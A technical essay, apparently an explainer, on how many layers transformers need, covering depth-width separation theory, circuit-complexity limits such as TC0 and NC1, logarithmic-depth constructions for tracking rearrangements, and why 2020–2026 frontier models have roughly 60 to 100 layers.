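The threshold for a width of 1,000 is 6.3 layers. *Limits to Depth Efficiencies of Self-Attention*, an earlier version of the work by Levine, Wies and colleagues, calculates that matching a six-layer network of that width would require a width of about 200,000 with three layers, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ with two. These are minimums, and *It's not that deep!* points out that they don't guarantee a shallow network that wide would match the deep one. Above the threshold, a shallower network of moderate width can reach a higher separation rank than a deep one. Whether it can reproduce the deep network's function exactly is an open conjecture.

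Taken literally, the theory sets the threshold for a model of width 8,192 at about 8 layers, which would put over 90 layers of a 100-layer model in the range where depth has no special advantage. In experiments, the threshold was much higher. Levine and colleagues trained ordinary Transformers, including the parts the theory omits, at depths of 6, 12, 18, 24, 30, 36 and 48 layers. The models had between 1 million and 600 million weights and learned to predict text from Wikipedia, books and web pages. The deeper of two equally large networks did better only above a certain size, and that size was larger for deeper pairs. Some small networks did worse with more layers, which the theory had not predicted.

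The width d at which L layers stopped being enough closely followed the formula ln d = 5.039 + 0.0555L, which gives a width of about 2,200 for 48 layers. The theory also predicts exponential growth, but it has the width tripling with each added layer, while in the experiments it rose by less than 6%. The theory therefore explains why each size has a best depth but does not accurately predict that depth.

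Levine and colleagues extrapolated from the measurements and concluded that GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, 96 layers and a width of 12,288, was too deep for its size. They estimated that 80 layers and a width of 13,500 would be best. By the same formula, most of the smaller GPT-3 models were too shallow, and a model with a trillion weights would do best with 95 layers and a width of about 30,000.

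### What remains open for current models

Newer experiments also found an advantage for width. In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) trained 30 Transformers with 17 million to 7 billion weights. They estimated that the best depth grows as the 0.12 power of compute and the best width as the 0.34 power, so with ten times the compute, the best model has about 1.3 times the layers and 2.2 times the width. At the largest scale, a 64-layer model predicted text worse than a 32-layer model of similar size. This agrees with the formula of Levine and colleagues, in which 64 layers is the best depth only for models of about 22 billion weights.

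That formula assumes that the number of weights is 12Ld², which doesn't hold for mixture-of-experts models, and the largest model it was tested on had 600 million weights. According to *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025), existing theory can't separate the benefits of width and depth from the effect of having more weights.

These experiments measure average accuracy at predicting ordinary text. Predicting most words probably doesn't require a long chain of dependent steps, so the average could hide an advantage of depth on the few words that do. Deep stacks are also harder to train, so a deeper model may score lower because training went badly, even if the extra layers could have helped.

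### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that progress on many important problems requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They call a problem parallel if a network of polynomial width can solve it with a number of layers that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input length, and inherently serial otherwise. This is a strict standard for seriality, because following a chain of pointers by repeated doubling counts as parallel even though any fixed number of layers is too few for long enough chains. Nobody has proved that any polynomial-time problem is inherently serial, though most complexity theorists believe that some are.

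Liu and colleagues name four kinds of problem that they believe are inherently serial, and their case is stronger for some than for others:

- Cellular automata are rows of cells that change together according to a fixed rule. In the automaton known as Rule 110, each cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours, but the system can imitate any computer program. Predicting a cell many steps ahead is therefore as hard as running an arbitrary program.
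- In many-body mechanics, the task is to predict where moving particles will be. Fredkin and Toffoli showed in 1982 that billiard balls bouncing off walls and each other can also imitate any program.
- For sequential decisions, Liu and colleagues construct problems in which choosing even an approximately optimal action is inherently serial.
- For mathematical questions, they argue by analogy. A word problem forms a graph of arithmetic steps, and evaluating arbitrary graphs of this kind is hard to do in parallel. A grade-school problem has only a handful of steps, so the analogy doesn't establish that real questions need more than a hundred layers.

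These results concern the hardest cases. Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may handle most cases in practice, or give good enough approximate answers.

The evidence consists of other groups' results, reinterpreted without new experiments. In the board game Hex, programs played better when they searched more positions before each move. A larger search adds total work as well as serial steps, so this result can't separate their effects. The evidence from maths benchmarks is better because the comparison holds the number of written tokens fixed. On four benchmarks, one long chain of reasoning beat a majority vote among several shorter ones.

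Only one of the comparisons is between width and depth inside a network, and it comes from simulated bodies learning to move and handle objects. On the Humanoid task, which had the most observations and possible actions of the three shown, a network with 8 layers of width 256 outperformed one with 4 layers of width 4,096. The wide network had more than a hundred times as many weights between its hidden layers, so width did not make up for depth there. This is only one task, and the result doesn't show whether the shallow network was unable to represent a good strategy or merely failed to learn one.

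### Representable does not mean learnable

Weights that solve a problem may exist, but training may never find them. In *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) prove that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the error, can't learn the repeated tent map even in a network deep enough to represent it exactly.

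One version of the target switches between +1 and −1 about 2ⁿ times along the interval. Early in training, a small change to any weight alters the network's output smoothly, so any improvement where the target is +1 almost exactly cancels the harm where it is −1. The gradient is therefore exponentially small, and the error barely moves in any reasonable number of steps.

Malach and colleagues also prove, more generally, that gradient descent on a deep network can't learn a function unless some three-layer network, possibly a very wide one, can approximate it at least slightly better than a constant guess. They conclude that essentially no function is both efficiently learnable and "truly deep", meaning that shallow networks can't approximate it even weakly. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (2019) had raised the same concern about fractal-like data.

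This weakens Telgarsky's example as an explanation of why deep networks work in practice, though the proof assumes a fixed number of inputs, a standard random starting point, smooth units instead of ReLU, and gradients averaged over all possible data. Real training estimates gradients from small samples, and Malach and colleagues cite a result that training on one example at a time can in principle imitate any efficient learning algorithm.

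Shallow networks seem to do slightly better than a constant guess on the functions of Eldan and Shamir, so the theorem doesn't apply to those functions, and depth can still make the difference between a rough approximation and a good one. In the experiments in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021), three-layer networks were better than two-layer networks at learning whether a point lies inside a ball, even when the two-layer networks had many more weights.

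For a problem like cup tracking, whether a deep network can learn the task may depend on the training examples. If every example had 1,000 random rearrangements, a shallow network would probably do no better than chance, and by the same reasoning a deep one would get almost no signal to learn from. If the examples ranged from one rearrangement to 1,000, a shallow network could solve the short ones, and this argument would no longer rule out a deep network learning the longer ones.

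## How many layers a problem needs as it grows

A network can learn to track 1,000 rearrangements only if some setting of its weights tracks them correctly, and with too few layers there may be no such setting. To study how many layers a problem needs as its input grows, theorists compare Transformers with circuits of logic gates, whose limits they have investigated since the 1980s.

### Circuits of fixed depth

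A circuit takes a string of bits, passes them through gates such as AND, OR and NOT, and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Size corresponds to total work and depth to serial depth. Each circuit accepts inputs of one length, so solving a problem for all input lengths takes a family of circuits, one for each length n.

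A problem is in the class AC0 if a family of circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates solves it with the same depth at every input length n and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with n. An AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. The class TC0 also allows threshold gates, which compare the number of 1s among their inputs with a fixed value, so these circuits can count.

Adding two long numbers is in AC0, even though a carry can travel through many columns. In 2745 + 1258, the units column produces a carry, and the tens and hundreds columns each add up to 9, so they pass it on to the thousands. In general, a column receives a carry if some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to 9. A circuit can check this with one AND gate for each possible starting column and an OR gate to combine the results. A Transformer can do the same in one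 attention step, with each column attending to the nearest column to its right that doesn't add up to 9. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists multi-digit addition among the tasks that a fixed number of layers can't compute, but this is wrong for two numbers.

Parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, does need counting. For eight bits, nine threshold gates are enough. Eight of them test whether the number of 1s is at least 1, less than 2, at least 3, less than 4, and so on up to less than 8. These tests form four pairs, such as "at least 3" and "less than 4". Both gates in a pair output 1 if the count is the one odd number that passes both tests, which is 3 in this example. Otherwise, exactly one does. The eight gates produce five 1s if the count is odd and four if it is even, and the ninth gate tests whether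 there are more than four. A string of any even length n can be handled with n + 1 gates, still in two levels. Without threshold gates, no circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute parity at every length. The encyclopedia article *TC (complexity)* credits the proofs to Furst, Saxe and Sipser (1984) and Håstad (1989).

### Why a forward pass fits in such a circuit

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, sketch how to turn a Transformer into a circuit. Suppose the number of bits in each hidden-state number grows no faster than the logarithm of the context length T, so that a text of 1,000 tokens uses about 10 bits per number. A table of every product of two 10-bit numbers has 2²⁰ rows, or about a million. Such tables grow only polynomially with T, so a circuit can multiply, divide or take an exponential in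 a few levels of gates by looking up the answer.

The remaining work is adding up long lists, such as the T weighted values in an attention step or the d products in one row of a matrix multiplication. Threshold gates can do this in a fixed number of levels, because the task is mostly counting the 1s in each binary column. Each layer therefore becomes a block of gates of fixed depth. If a block had 20 levels, a 100-layer model would become a circuit with 2,000 levels, however long the input was.

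So any problem that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve in one pass, at every length, is in TC0. London and Kanade credit this result to a 2023 proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, which David Chiang later extended to numbers with polynomially many bits. TC0 is only an upper limit for ordinary Transformers. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that Transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve exactly the problems in TC0 if they may also read a polynomial number of filler tokens.

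### Precision and width

Whether a model can count depends on its numerical precision. If every number has 16 bits however long the text is, a running total can take at most 65,536 values, and in the arithmetic that London and Kanade assume, a total that reaches its maximum stays there. AND, OR and NOT gates can simulate such a total in fixed depth, so the whole model falls into AC0. It follows, without relying on any conjecture, that no Transformer with fixed precision and a fixed number of layers can compute parity for strings of every length.

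What a fixed number of layers can compute also depends on how attention combines positions. Yuan and colleagues report that models whose heads each read only a single top-scoring position also stay within AC0. These heads lack the form of counting that averaging over many positions provides.

Extra width doesn't move a model from AC0 to TC0, provided the width grows at most polynomially with the length of the text. A wider hidden state adds gates to the circuit's existing levels. Svete and colleagues prove that Transformers with fixed precision stay in AC0 at any polynomial width, and that those with logarithmic precision stay in TC0. Raising precision beyond logarithmic doesn't add computational power either. These results don't cover the exponentially wide lookup tables that can replace depth.

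Each hidden state needs enough bits to distinguish the positions, so width times bits per number must be at least about log₂T. A million positions require 20 bits, and a state of 8,192 16-bit numbers has 131,072, so large models have far more than this condition requires. The constructions that reach TC0 need growing precision only for the values a model computes as it runs. In this theory, then, storing the weights at low precision, a common way to save memory, does not reduce what a model can compute.

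### Which limits rest on a conjecture

Nobody has proved that the cup-tracking problem is outside TC0. The argument that it is relies on NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits with polynomial size, depth that grows as the logarithm of n, and at most two inputs per gate. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most theorists believe that NC1 also contains problems outside TC0, but this is unproven, as *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) notes.

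Barrington showed in 1989 that composing rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. His proof encodes logic gates as cup moves. Suppose that a switch x controls the move 23451, which sends every cup one place to the right and the last cup to the front, and a switch y controls the move 31524. The instructions are:

- 23451 if x is on
- 31524 if y is on
- 51234, which reverses the move 23451, if x is on
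- 24153, which reverses the move 31524, if y is on

If x is off, the two moves under y cancel out, and if y is off, the two moves under x cancel out. If both are on, the four moves combine into 35214, which changes the order A B C D E to D C A E B. The cups end up out of place exactly when x and y are both on, so the list computes x AND y.

The combined move, like 23451 and 31524, carries the cups around a single ring of five places, so it can serve as a switched move inside a larger AND. Small adjustments give NOT and OR. Each level of nesting makes the list four times as long, so a circuit with log₂n levels becomes a list of at most n² instructions. Tracking four cups is in TC0, and the method fails with four cups because after three levels of nesting they always return to where they started.

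If threshold circuits of fixed depth could track five cups at every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path links two points in a network, is at least as hard. When the links are one-way, the problem is complete for NL, a class that contains NC1 (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*). So if TC0 differs from NC1, as conjectured, no fixed number of layers can solve either problem at every input size.

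The conjecture was still open in August 2026, according to the open-problem page *TC0 wires*. The best known bound of its kind is that a threshold circuit of depth d needs about n^(1 + 2.41^−d) wires to compute the parity of n bits, which is only about 1.2 million wires for a million bits at depth 5. Chen and Tell proved in 2019 that TC0 would be separate from NC1 if, for every constant c above 1, a problem such as cup tracking needed about n^(1 + c^−d) wires. The natural-proofs barrier rules out a broad family of proof methods, because threshold circuits can probably compute functions that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones.

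In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a long-open question about circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of operating on bits. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes, which include TC0 and NC1.

### Eight rearrangements in three rounds

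These limits apply when the number of layers is fixed. If that number can grow with the input, even very slowly, cup tracking and connectivity become solvable.

For the cups, the method is to combine neighbouring instructions before applying any of them to the row. Take 42315 followed by 12534. The first move sends the cup in first place to fourth, and the next sends the cup in fourth place to third, so together they send it from first to third. Working out the other four places in the same way gives 32514. Eight rearrangements reduce to one in three rounds:

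| Round | Rearrangements left |
|---|---|
| Start | 42315, 12534, 35142, 21345, 13245, 51234, 12354, 23451 |
| 1 | 32514, 35241, 52134, 23415 |
| 2 | 25134, 53241 |
| 3 | 31524 |

Applying 31524 to A B C D E gives B D A E C, the same order as making the eight moves one at a time. The pairs have to stay in sequence, but the grouping doesn't matter. For three moves a, b and c, combining a with b and then adding c gives the same result as combining b with c and then putting a in front.

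As with the tree-shaped sum, the number of rounds is log₂n, rounded up, so 1,000 rearrangements take ten. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a Transformer can use this method for every regular language, meaning any set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise in one reading. The cups fit this description because their order is always one of 120 states, and each instruction determines the next state from the current one. Each token stands for a small table from old states to new ones, and composing two tables gives a table of the same size. More generally, if b layers can combine two items, and the grouping doesn't affect the result, then about b × log₂n layers can combine n items.

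The layers must also track which positions hold the partial results for the current round. The construction finds these positions by dividing position numbers, using a seven-layer routine that Merrill and Sabharwal designed. If every round uses the same weights, each round takes 8 layers, and 9 more layers complete the computation. If each layer has its own weights, as in a standard Transformer, each round takes 4 layers and the total is 4⌈log₂n⌉ + 5, where the brackets mean rounding up.

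### Graph connectivity and its cost in tokens

In every round, the construction for connectivity also doubles the length of the paths it can find. It starts with a table of which pairs of points have a direct link. Each round checks for every pair i and j whether the paths found so far lead from i to some point k and from k to j. The table covers paths of up to two links after one round, four after two, and eight after three. In a graph of 128 points, seven rounds are enough. Each round takes 2 layers and the rest of the procedure takes 18.

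Merrill and Sabharwal solve these formulas for the largest input that a given number of layers can handle. They report string lengths of 107 for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80. These figures ignore the rounding in ⌈log₂n⌉, which is needed because a model can't run part of a round. With the rounding, the formula guarantees only lengths of 64 and 262,144.

| Layers | Rearrangements, separate weights in each layer | Rearrangements, same weights in each round | Points in a graph |
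|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 4 | 128 |
| 80 | 262,144 | 256 | 2.1 billion |
| 100 | 8.4 million | 2,048 | 2.2 trillion |

The graph sizes are misleading because the construction checks all triples of points at once, which takes n³ padding tokens for a graph of n points. That is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion points. A context of a million tokens has room for a graph of 99 points, and 32 layers are enough for that. The construction also uses some attention heads without a mask, unlike a standard language model.

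Merrill and Sabharwal list problems that Transformers couldn't solve even if the number of layers grew as a power of the logarithm of the input length, unless NC equals P, which is widely believed to be false. The problems include working out the output of an arbitrary circuit and deciding whether a set of if-then rules is consistent. Liu and colleagues call problems of this kind inherently serial.

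### What trained models reach

To find out whether training finds such solutions, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary Transformers on the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, which are enough for Barrington's theorem. They used 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements, and the model had to give the combined result after each rearrangement. One series of models had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, and the other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. For each size, they recorded the last position at which the best training run was still right at least 95% of the time.

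The number of layers followed the line 4.8 log₂n − 15.8, where n is the last position a model could handle, so doubling n took 4.8 more layers. By this line, a 6-layer model can handle about 23 rearrangements and a 24-layer model about 310. Width helped much less, with each doubling adding only about 7 rearrangements. If both trends continued, a 6-layer model would need a width of several hundred trillion to match the 24-layer model.

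The trained models did far better than the theoretical construction, which guarantees only 16 rearrangements with 24 layers, so the sizes in the table above are minimums. The models probably combined more than two instructions at a time in the early layers, though the experiment included no analysis of their internals. The experiment is good evidence that training can find logarithmic-depth solutions, but the width trend rests on four values, both trends come from the best of several runs, and the lengths are a few hundred at most. Extending the depth trend to 1,000 rearrangements gives 32 layers.

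### Layers as rounds of communication

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, reach similar conclusions without circuits, by comparing a Transformer with a cluster of machines that each have too little memory for the whole input. In each round, every machine can do any amount of computation on the data it holds. The machines then exchange messages, and each can send and receive only as much as fits in its memory. Designers of data-processing systems use this model because communication is often the slow part.

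An attention layer can carry out one round, with tokens acting as the machines and attention passing messages between them. Sanford and colleagues prove that a Transformer with R + 1 layers can imitate any method that takes R rounds. The main difficulty is that attention averages the messages a token receives at once. They write each message several times in a redundant code so that the token can recover the messages from the average. This requires a width of roughly the fourth power of each machine's memory. With a million tokens and a width of 5,000, each machine could hold about four numbers, ignoring constant factors.

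A cluster of computers can simulate a Transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its layers. One group of machines holds the tokens, another compares queries with keys for every pair of tokens, and a third passes the results back. A limit on how quickly clusters can solve a problem therefore also limits Transformers. One such problem is to tell whether a graph is a single ring of N points or two separate rings of N/2. Most researchers in the area believe this takes a number of rounds proportional to log N, because information has to travel around the ring and each round can at best multiply its reach. If so, a Transformer whose width is small relative to the input needs a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the longest distance in the graph.

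This result rests on a different conjecture from TC0 ≠ NC1. It gives a rate at which the number of layers must grow, while the circuit argument shows only that no fixed number is enough. It also allows each token unlimited computation between attention steps, so more powerful feed-forward layers wouldn't avoid the limit. The width must be restricted because a token with enough room for the whole input could find the answer without any further communication.

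Sanford and colleagues also studied a pointer-following task with exact layer counts. In the string baebcabebdea, the last letter is a. The most recent earlier a is followed by b, so one hop gives b. The most recent b before that one is followed by c, so two hops give c. A Transformer with ⌊log₂k⌋ + 2 layers, a fixed width and one attention head can follow k hops by repeatedly doubling the number of hops, as in Hillis and Steele's method. A thousand hops take 11 layers.

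Small Transformers trained on the task matched this formula. Models with four layers managed up to 4 hops, five layers 8, and six layers 16, the longest chain tested. Their attention patterns also resembled the steps of the construction, which is stronger evidence than the scores alone that they used the doubling method and had not simply memorised the 100-letter strings.

Recurrent networks do badly on the hops, although reading one instruction at a time works well for the cups. The hops run backwards through the text, so a network that reads from left to right can't determine in advance which letters it will need. Sanford and colleagues prove that such a network needs either k layers or a very large state. They prove similar limits for two forms of attention that take less computation, one that approximates the attention weights and one that reads a fixed window plus a few global tokens.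 The proofs don't cover designs that choose which entries to read for each query, such as the sparse layers of DeepSeek-V4.

### Extra rounds compared with a few written tokens

A model can also gain serial steps by writing tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal find that a logarithmic number of written tokens is much weaker than a logarithmic number of extra rounds of layers. With that many tokens, a Transformer of fixed depth can still solve only problems in TC0.

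A circuit can get the same result by checking every text the model could write, all in parallel. For each text, it tests whether every token is the one the model would choose after the tokens before it. Only one text passes, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows it. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a logarithmic number of tokens is about ten, and a vocabulary of 100,000 gives 10⁵⁰ possible texts of that length. Checking that many is infeasible in practice, but the number grows only polynomially with the length of the prompt, so the definition of TC0 allows it.

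Ten written tokens carry at most about 170 bits from one pass to the next, while an extra round of layers starts from the hidden states at every position. In the cup problem, the first round of pairing 1,000 rearrangements leaves 500 partial results, and the next round needs them all. The theorem does not cover longer chains of thought. For the pointer task, Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer Transformer of modest width must write at least k tokens to follow k hops.

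### A strict hierarchy by depth

Proving that deeper Transformers can solve more problems requires ruling out every possible shallower design. London and Kanade do this for models with fixed precision and a polynomial number of filler tokens. They show that for any number of layers l, there is a larger number m such that m layers can solve some problem that l layers can't. In their construction, two Transformer layers simulate one level of a circuit. The first copies each gate's inputs to where they are needed, and the second combines them. They then use Håstad's theorem that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with one more level can compute functions that no polynomial-size circuit without that level can compute. The result doesn't rest on a conjecture, but it doesn't show that every extra layer helps, and the proof doesn't carry over to models with growing precision.

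In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) study Transformers that use no filler tokens and round every value to a fixed precision except inside attention, which can therefore still count. They prove that these Transformers are equivalent to programs of the same depth in a small language called C-RASP, and that deeper programs, and so deeper Transformers, can do strictly more than shallower ones. In their experiments, the theory also predicted how many layers Transformers without position codes needed to generalise on a family of tasks with sequential dependencies.

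### What this means for a fixed model

The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, while a real model has a fixed number of layers and a maximum context length, so strictly speaking they don't prove that the model fails on any input it can accept. If a problem is outside TC0, every family of circuits with fixed depth and polynomial size fails at some length, but the theorem doesn't identify that length. A large enough lookup table can solve the problem at any single length. The usual conjecture, TC0 ≠ NC1, in principle allows circuits that fail at some lengths and succeed at infinitely many others. He and colleagues therefore had to make a stronger assumption for their results, that every circuit family of fixed depth and polynomial size fails on some input at all sufficiently large lengths. Even this assumption doesn't specify what length is large enough.

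The constructions and experiments give numbers for models of practical size. A standard 100-layer Transformer is deep enough to track at least 8.4 million rearrangements, more than fit in a million-token context. Circuit theory therefore doesn't explain why a 100-layer model would fail to track five cups through 1,000 moves. More likely causes are that training never found the pairing method or that too few layers are free for it. A move in a real prompt looks something like "swap the first and fourth cups", so the model must first turn several tokens into one rearrangement. If that and other processing left 40 layers, the trend in the trained models would put the limit at about 3,000 moves, and each further 4.8 layers lost would halve it.

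A model runs out of layers sooner on problems without a shortcut. Even if each layer looked up the result of several small steps at once, a 100-layer model could do a few hundred steps at most.

Brains face a similar constraint. In *Connectionist Models and Their Properties*, Feldman and Ballard (1982) pointed out that a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, while people can recognise a picture or understand a word in a few hundred milliseconds. These tasks must therefore take no more than about 100 steps in a row. Feldman and Ballard concluded that the brain relies on massive parallelism and that theories of the mind should use algorithms that fit this limit.

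The argument makes it plausible that a hundred layers are enough for much of perception and language. The comparison between layers and neurons is loose, since an attention layer can connect any two tokens, while a neuron connects directly to only a few thousand others. The argument also applies only to tasks that people finish in under a second. Someone watching a shell game updates the position of the cup after every move, so a longer game gives them more time and more steps, but a Transformer's forward pass has the same number of layers however long the game is.

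## Why large models have about a hundred layers

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has sixteen times as many weights as GPT-3 had in 2020, but it has 93 layers, and GPT-3 had 96.

### Layer counts since 2020

| Model | Released | Layers | Total weights | Weights each token uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 96 | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| PaLM | 2022 | 118 | 540 billion | 540 billion |
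| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 126 | 405 billion | 405 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 61 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 61 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Inkling | July 2026 | 66 | 975 billion | 41 billion |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 93 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September 2026 | 70 | 1.0 trillion | 42 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 72 | 1 trillion | 52 billion |
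| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 93 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

The first four rows come from the developers' technical reports, and the rest come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. Most of the recent models have between 60 and 95 layers, so "about a hundred" is a generous round figure. A model's size is a poor guide to its number of layers. Qwen3.8-27B has 64 layers, three more than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has about sixty times as many weights. Open models with 500 to 600 billion weights have between 40 and 92 layers.

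Most of the growth in model size since 2020 has gone into experts, and each token uses only a few of them. K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so it does less matrix arithmetic for each token than GPT-3, which uses all 175 billion of its weights.

Developers also count layers differently. A layer usually contains one step that moves information between tokens and one feed-forward step. Nvidia counts these steps as separate layers in Nemotron 3 Ultra, which gives it 108 layers (60 that move information between tokens and 48 feed-forward). GLM-5.4 has 78 layers but runs 28 of them twice, which gives 106 layer steps per token.

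K3 also complicates the count because 69 of its 93 layers use a linear form of attention, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Each of these layers keeps a running state of fixed size and updates it at every token. The chain of updates inside one layer can be as long as the text, so the proof that a pass chains at most L layer steps doesn't directly apply. But each update is a linear operation on the state, so hardware can combine neighbouring updates in pairs, as with the cup moves.

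Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the layer counts of their leading models. Pachocki's comparison of Astra with GPT-4 gives no layer count, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's.

### Each layer adds delay

A layer can't start on a token until the layer below has finished, so every layer adds to the time the token takes. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists an output speed of 32.9 tokens per second for K3. If each pass produces one token, the layers account for all of the time, and every layer takes equally long, then each token takes 30 milliseconds and each layer about 330 microseconds. The table shows what would happen if the model had more layers of the same kind.

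| Layers | Time per token | Tokens per second | Time to write 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 30 ms | 32.9 | 5 minutes |
| 186 | 61 ms | 16.5 | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 | 327 ms | 3.1 | 54 minutes |

These figures are rough. Many systems use speculative decoding, in which a small network drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. A pass then takes longer than the calculation assumes, but the delay would still grow in proportion to the number of layers.

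Adding chips doesn't remove this delay. If each chip holds a few layers, the chips can work on different users' texts at the same time. This keeps total output high, though each token still has to pass through every layer in turn. But chips can also split a single matrix multiplication between them, so a wider layer need not take much longer until communication between the chips becomes the slow part. A 25-layer model with a width of 16,384 has as many weights as a 100-layer model with a width of 8,192, and with enough chips it could generate text up to four times as fast.

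Providers compete on speed. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026), Amazon's Ergo, an open model with 1.1 trillion weights, generates up to 2,200 tokens per second in its fastest mode. At that rate, a 100-layer model that generated one token per pass would have about 4.5 microseconds for each layer.

Under the assumptions in the table, the number of layer steps per second is about 3,000 in all three rows. A 1,000-layer model would therefore do no more serial computation in a minute than a 93-layer model that writes out its reasoning. But the 93-layer model has to pass its results through a token, which carries only about 17 bits, every 93 steps. The deeper model could keep its results in a hidden state for 1,000 steps at a time.

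### Keeping signals usable in a deep stack

Deep networks are also harder to train. Training adjusts each weight using a signal passed backwards from the error at the output, and each layer multiplies that signal by some factor. If the factor were 0.9 in every layer, the first layer of a 100-layer network would receive about 1/38,000 of the signal. If it were 1.1, the signal would arrive about 14,000 times too strong. Residual connections avoid most of this problem. Because each step adds its output to a running vector, part of the signal can travel back along the sum without going through the steps.

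Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size, which keeps the numbers in a workable range, but its position affects how much of the starting vector survives. The original Transformer rescaled the running vector after every addition, an arrangement called post-norm. Suppose the vector and the update have the same length and point in unrelated directions. Their sum is √2 times as long, so rescaling shrinks the old part by a factor of √2. The original six-layer encoder had 12 such steps, which would leave 1/64 of the starting vector. A 100-layer model with the same arrangement would have 200, leaving about 10⁻³⁰.

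Most later models use pre-norm, which rescales only the copy of the vector that each step reads. The running vector then passes from bottom to top without shrinking, but it keeps getting longer. Under the same assumptions, it is about 14 times its original length after 200 steps, so the last step changes it by only 7%. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that a model could learn larger weights in its later layers to compensate, but that most training penalizes large weights, which discourages this.

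Designers have tried several ways around the problem. Google's Gemma models normalise both before and after each step. A.X K1 also used two sets of normalisation, but *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that A.X K2 drops the second set as redundant and normalises queries and keys before comparing them. Designers can also make each layer's updates small at the start of training. According to Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the updates in Arcee's Trinity Large start at about 1/√L of the usual size, where L is the number of layers. With 60 layers, that is about 0.13. Sixty updates of this size, in unrelated directions, add up to roughly one full-sized update.

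Two newer designs change the residual connection. Hyper-connections replace the single running vector with several parallel ones, four in most current models that use them, and a small learned matrix mixes them at each layer. If the matrices are unrestricted, repeated mixing can bring back the old problem, since amplifying by 10% per layer multiplies the vectors by about 300 after 60 layers. DeepSeek V4 uses manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which require the entries of each mixing matrix to be positive or zero and every row and column to sum to one. The product of two such matrices has the same property, so the mixing can't amplify the vectors at any depth.

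K3 uses attention residuals, which let a step draw selectively on the results of earlier layers. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the method. The 93 layers form eight blocks, and the model keeps a summary vector for each completed block. Before each attention or feed-forward step, it scores these summaries, the token's original vector and the sum so far in the current block, then combines them according to the scores. In the last block, it combines nine vectors. Scoring all 93 layers' outputs separately would give more choice but require storing them all. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, reports that attention residuals improve accuracy slightly but consistently, and raise the cost of training by about 4% and the cost of running the model by 2%.

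Neither design lengthens the chain of dependent steps, because each layer still reads only the output of lower layers. Both designs may help a deep model use the layers it has.

### Other uses for the same compute

Developers usually decide how much computation a training run will use before they choose the model's depth and width. The A.X K2 team planned for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips and treated the resulting number of operations as fixed. With a fixed budget, doubling the layers doubles the arithmetic per token, so the model can train on only half as much text. Doubling the arithmetic per token could instead make the model 1.4 times as wide.

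Fahim and Karim's experiments favoured spending most of any extra compute on width. Nvidia followed a similar pattern with Nemotron 3. From Super to Ultra, the width doubled from 4,096 to 8,192, while the layer count rose from 88 to 108, according to Raschka's *Nemotron 3 Ultra Latent MoE*. Zhipu's GLM-5 is larger than GLM-4.7 but has fewer layers and more experts. Moonshot instead increased the layer count from 61 in Kimi K2.7 Code to 93 in K3. K3 has 58 times the weights of Moonshot's 27-layer Kimi-Linear-48B but 3.4 times the layers.

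Depth also takes up memory, because every ordinary attention layer adds to the key-value cache. Raschka estimates that K3's cache grows by 27 KiB per token, or 27 GiB for about a million tokens, and nearly all of it comes from the 24 layers that don't use the running state. Doubling the number of layers of each kind would double the cache, while adding experts wouldn't enlarge it.

These trade-offs don't point to one correct layer count. If having too few or too many layers greatly reduced accuracy, teams building models of similar size would probably have settled on similar numbers, but the range from 40 to 92 suggests they haven't.

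### Do models use the layers they have?

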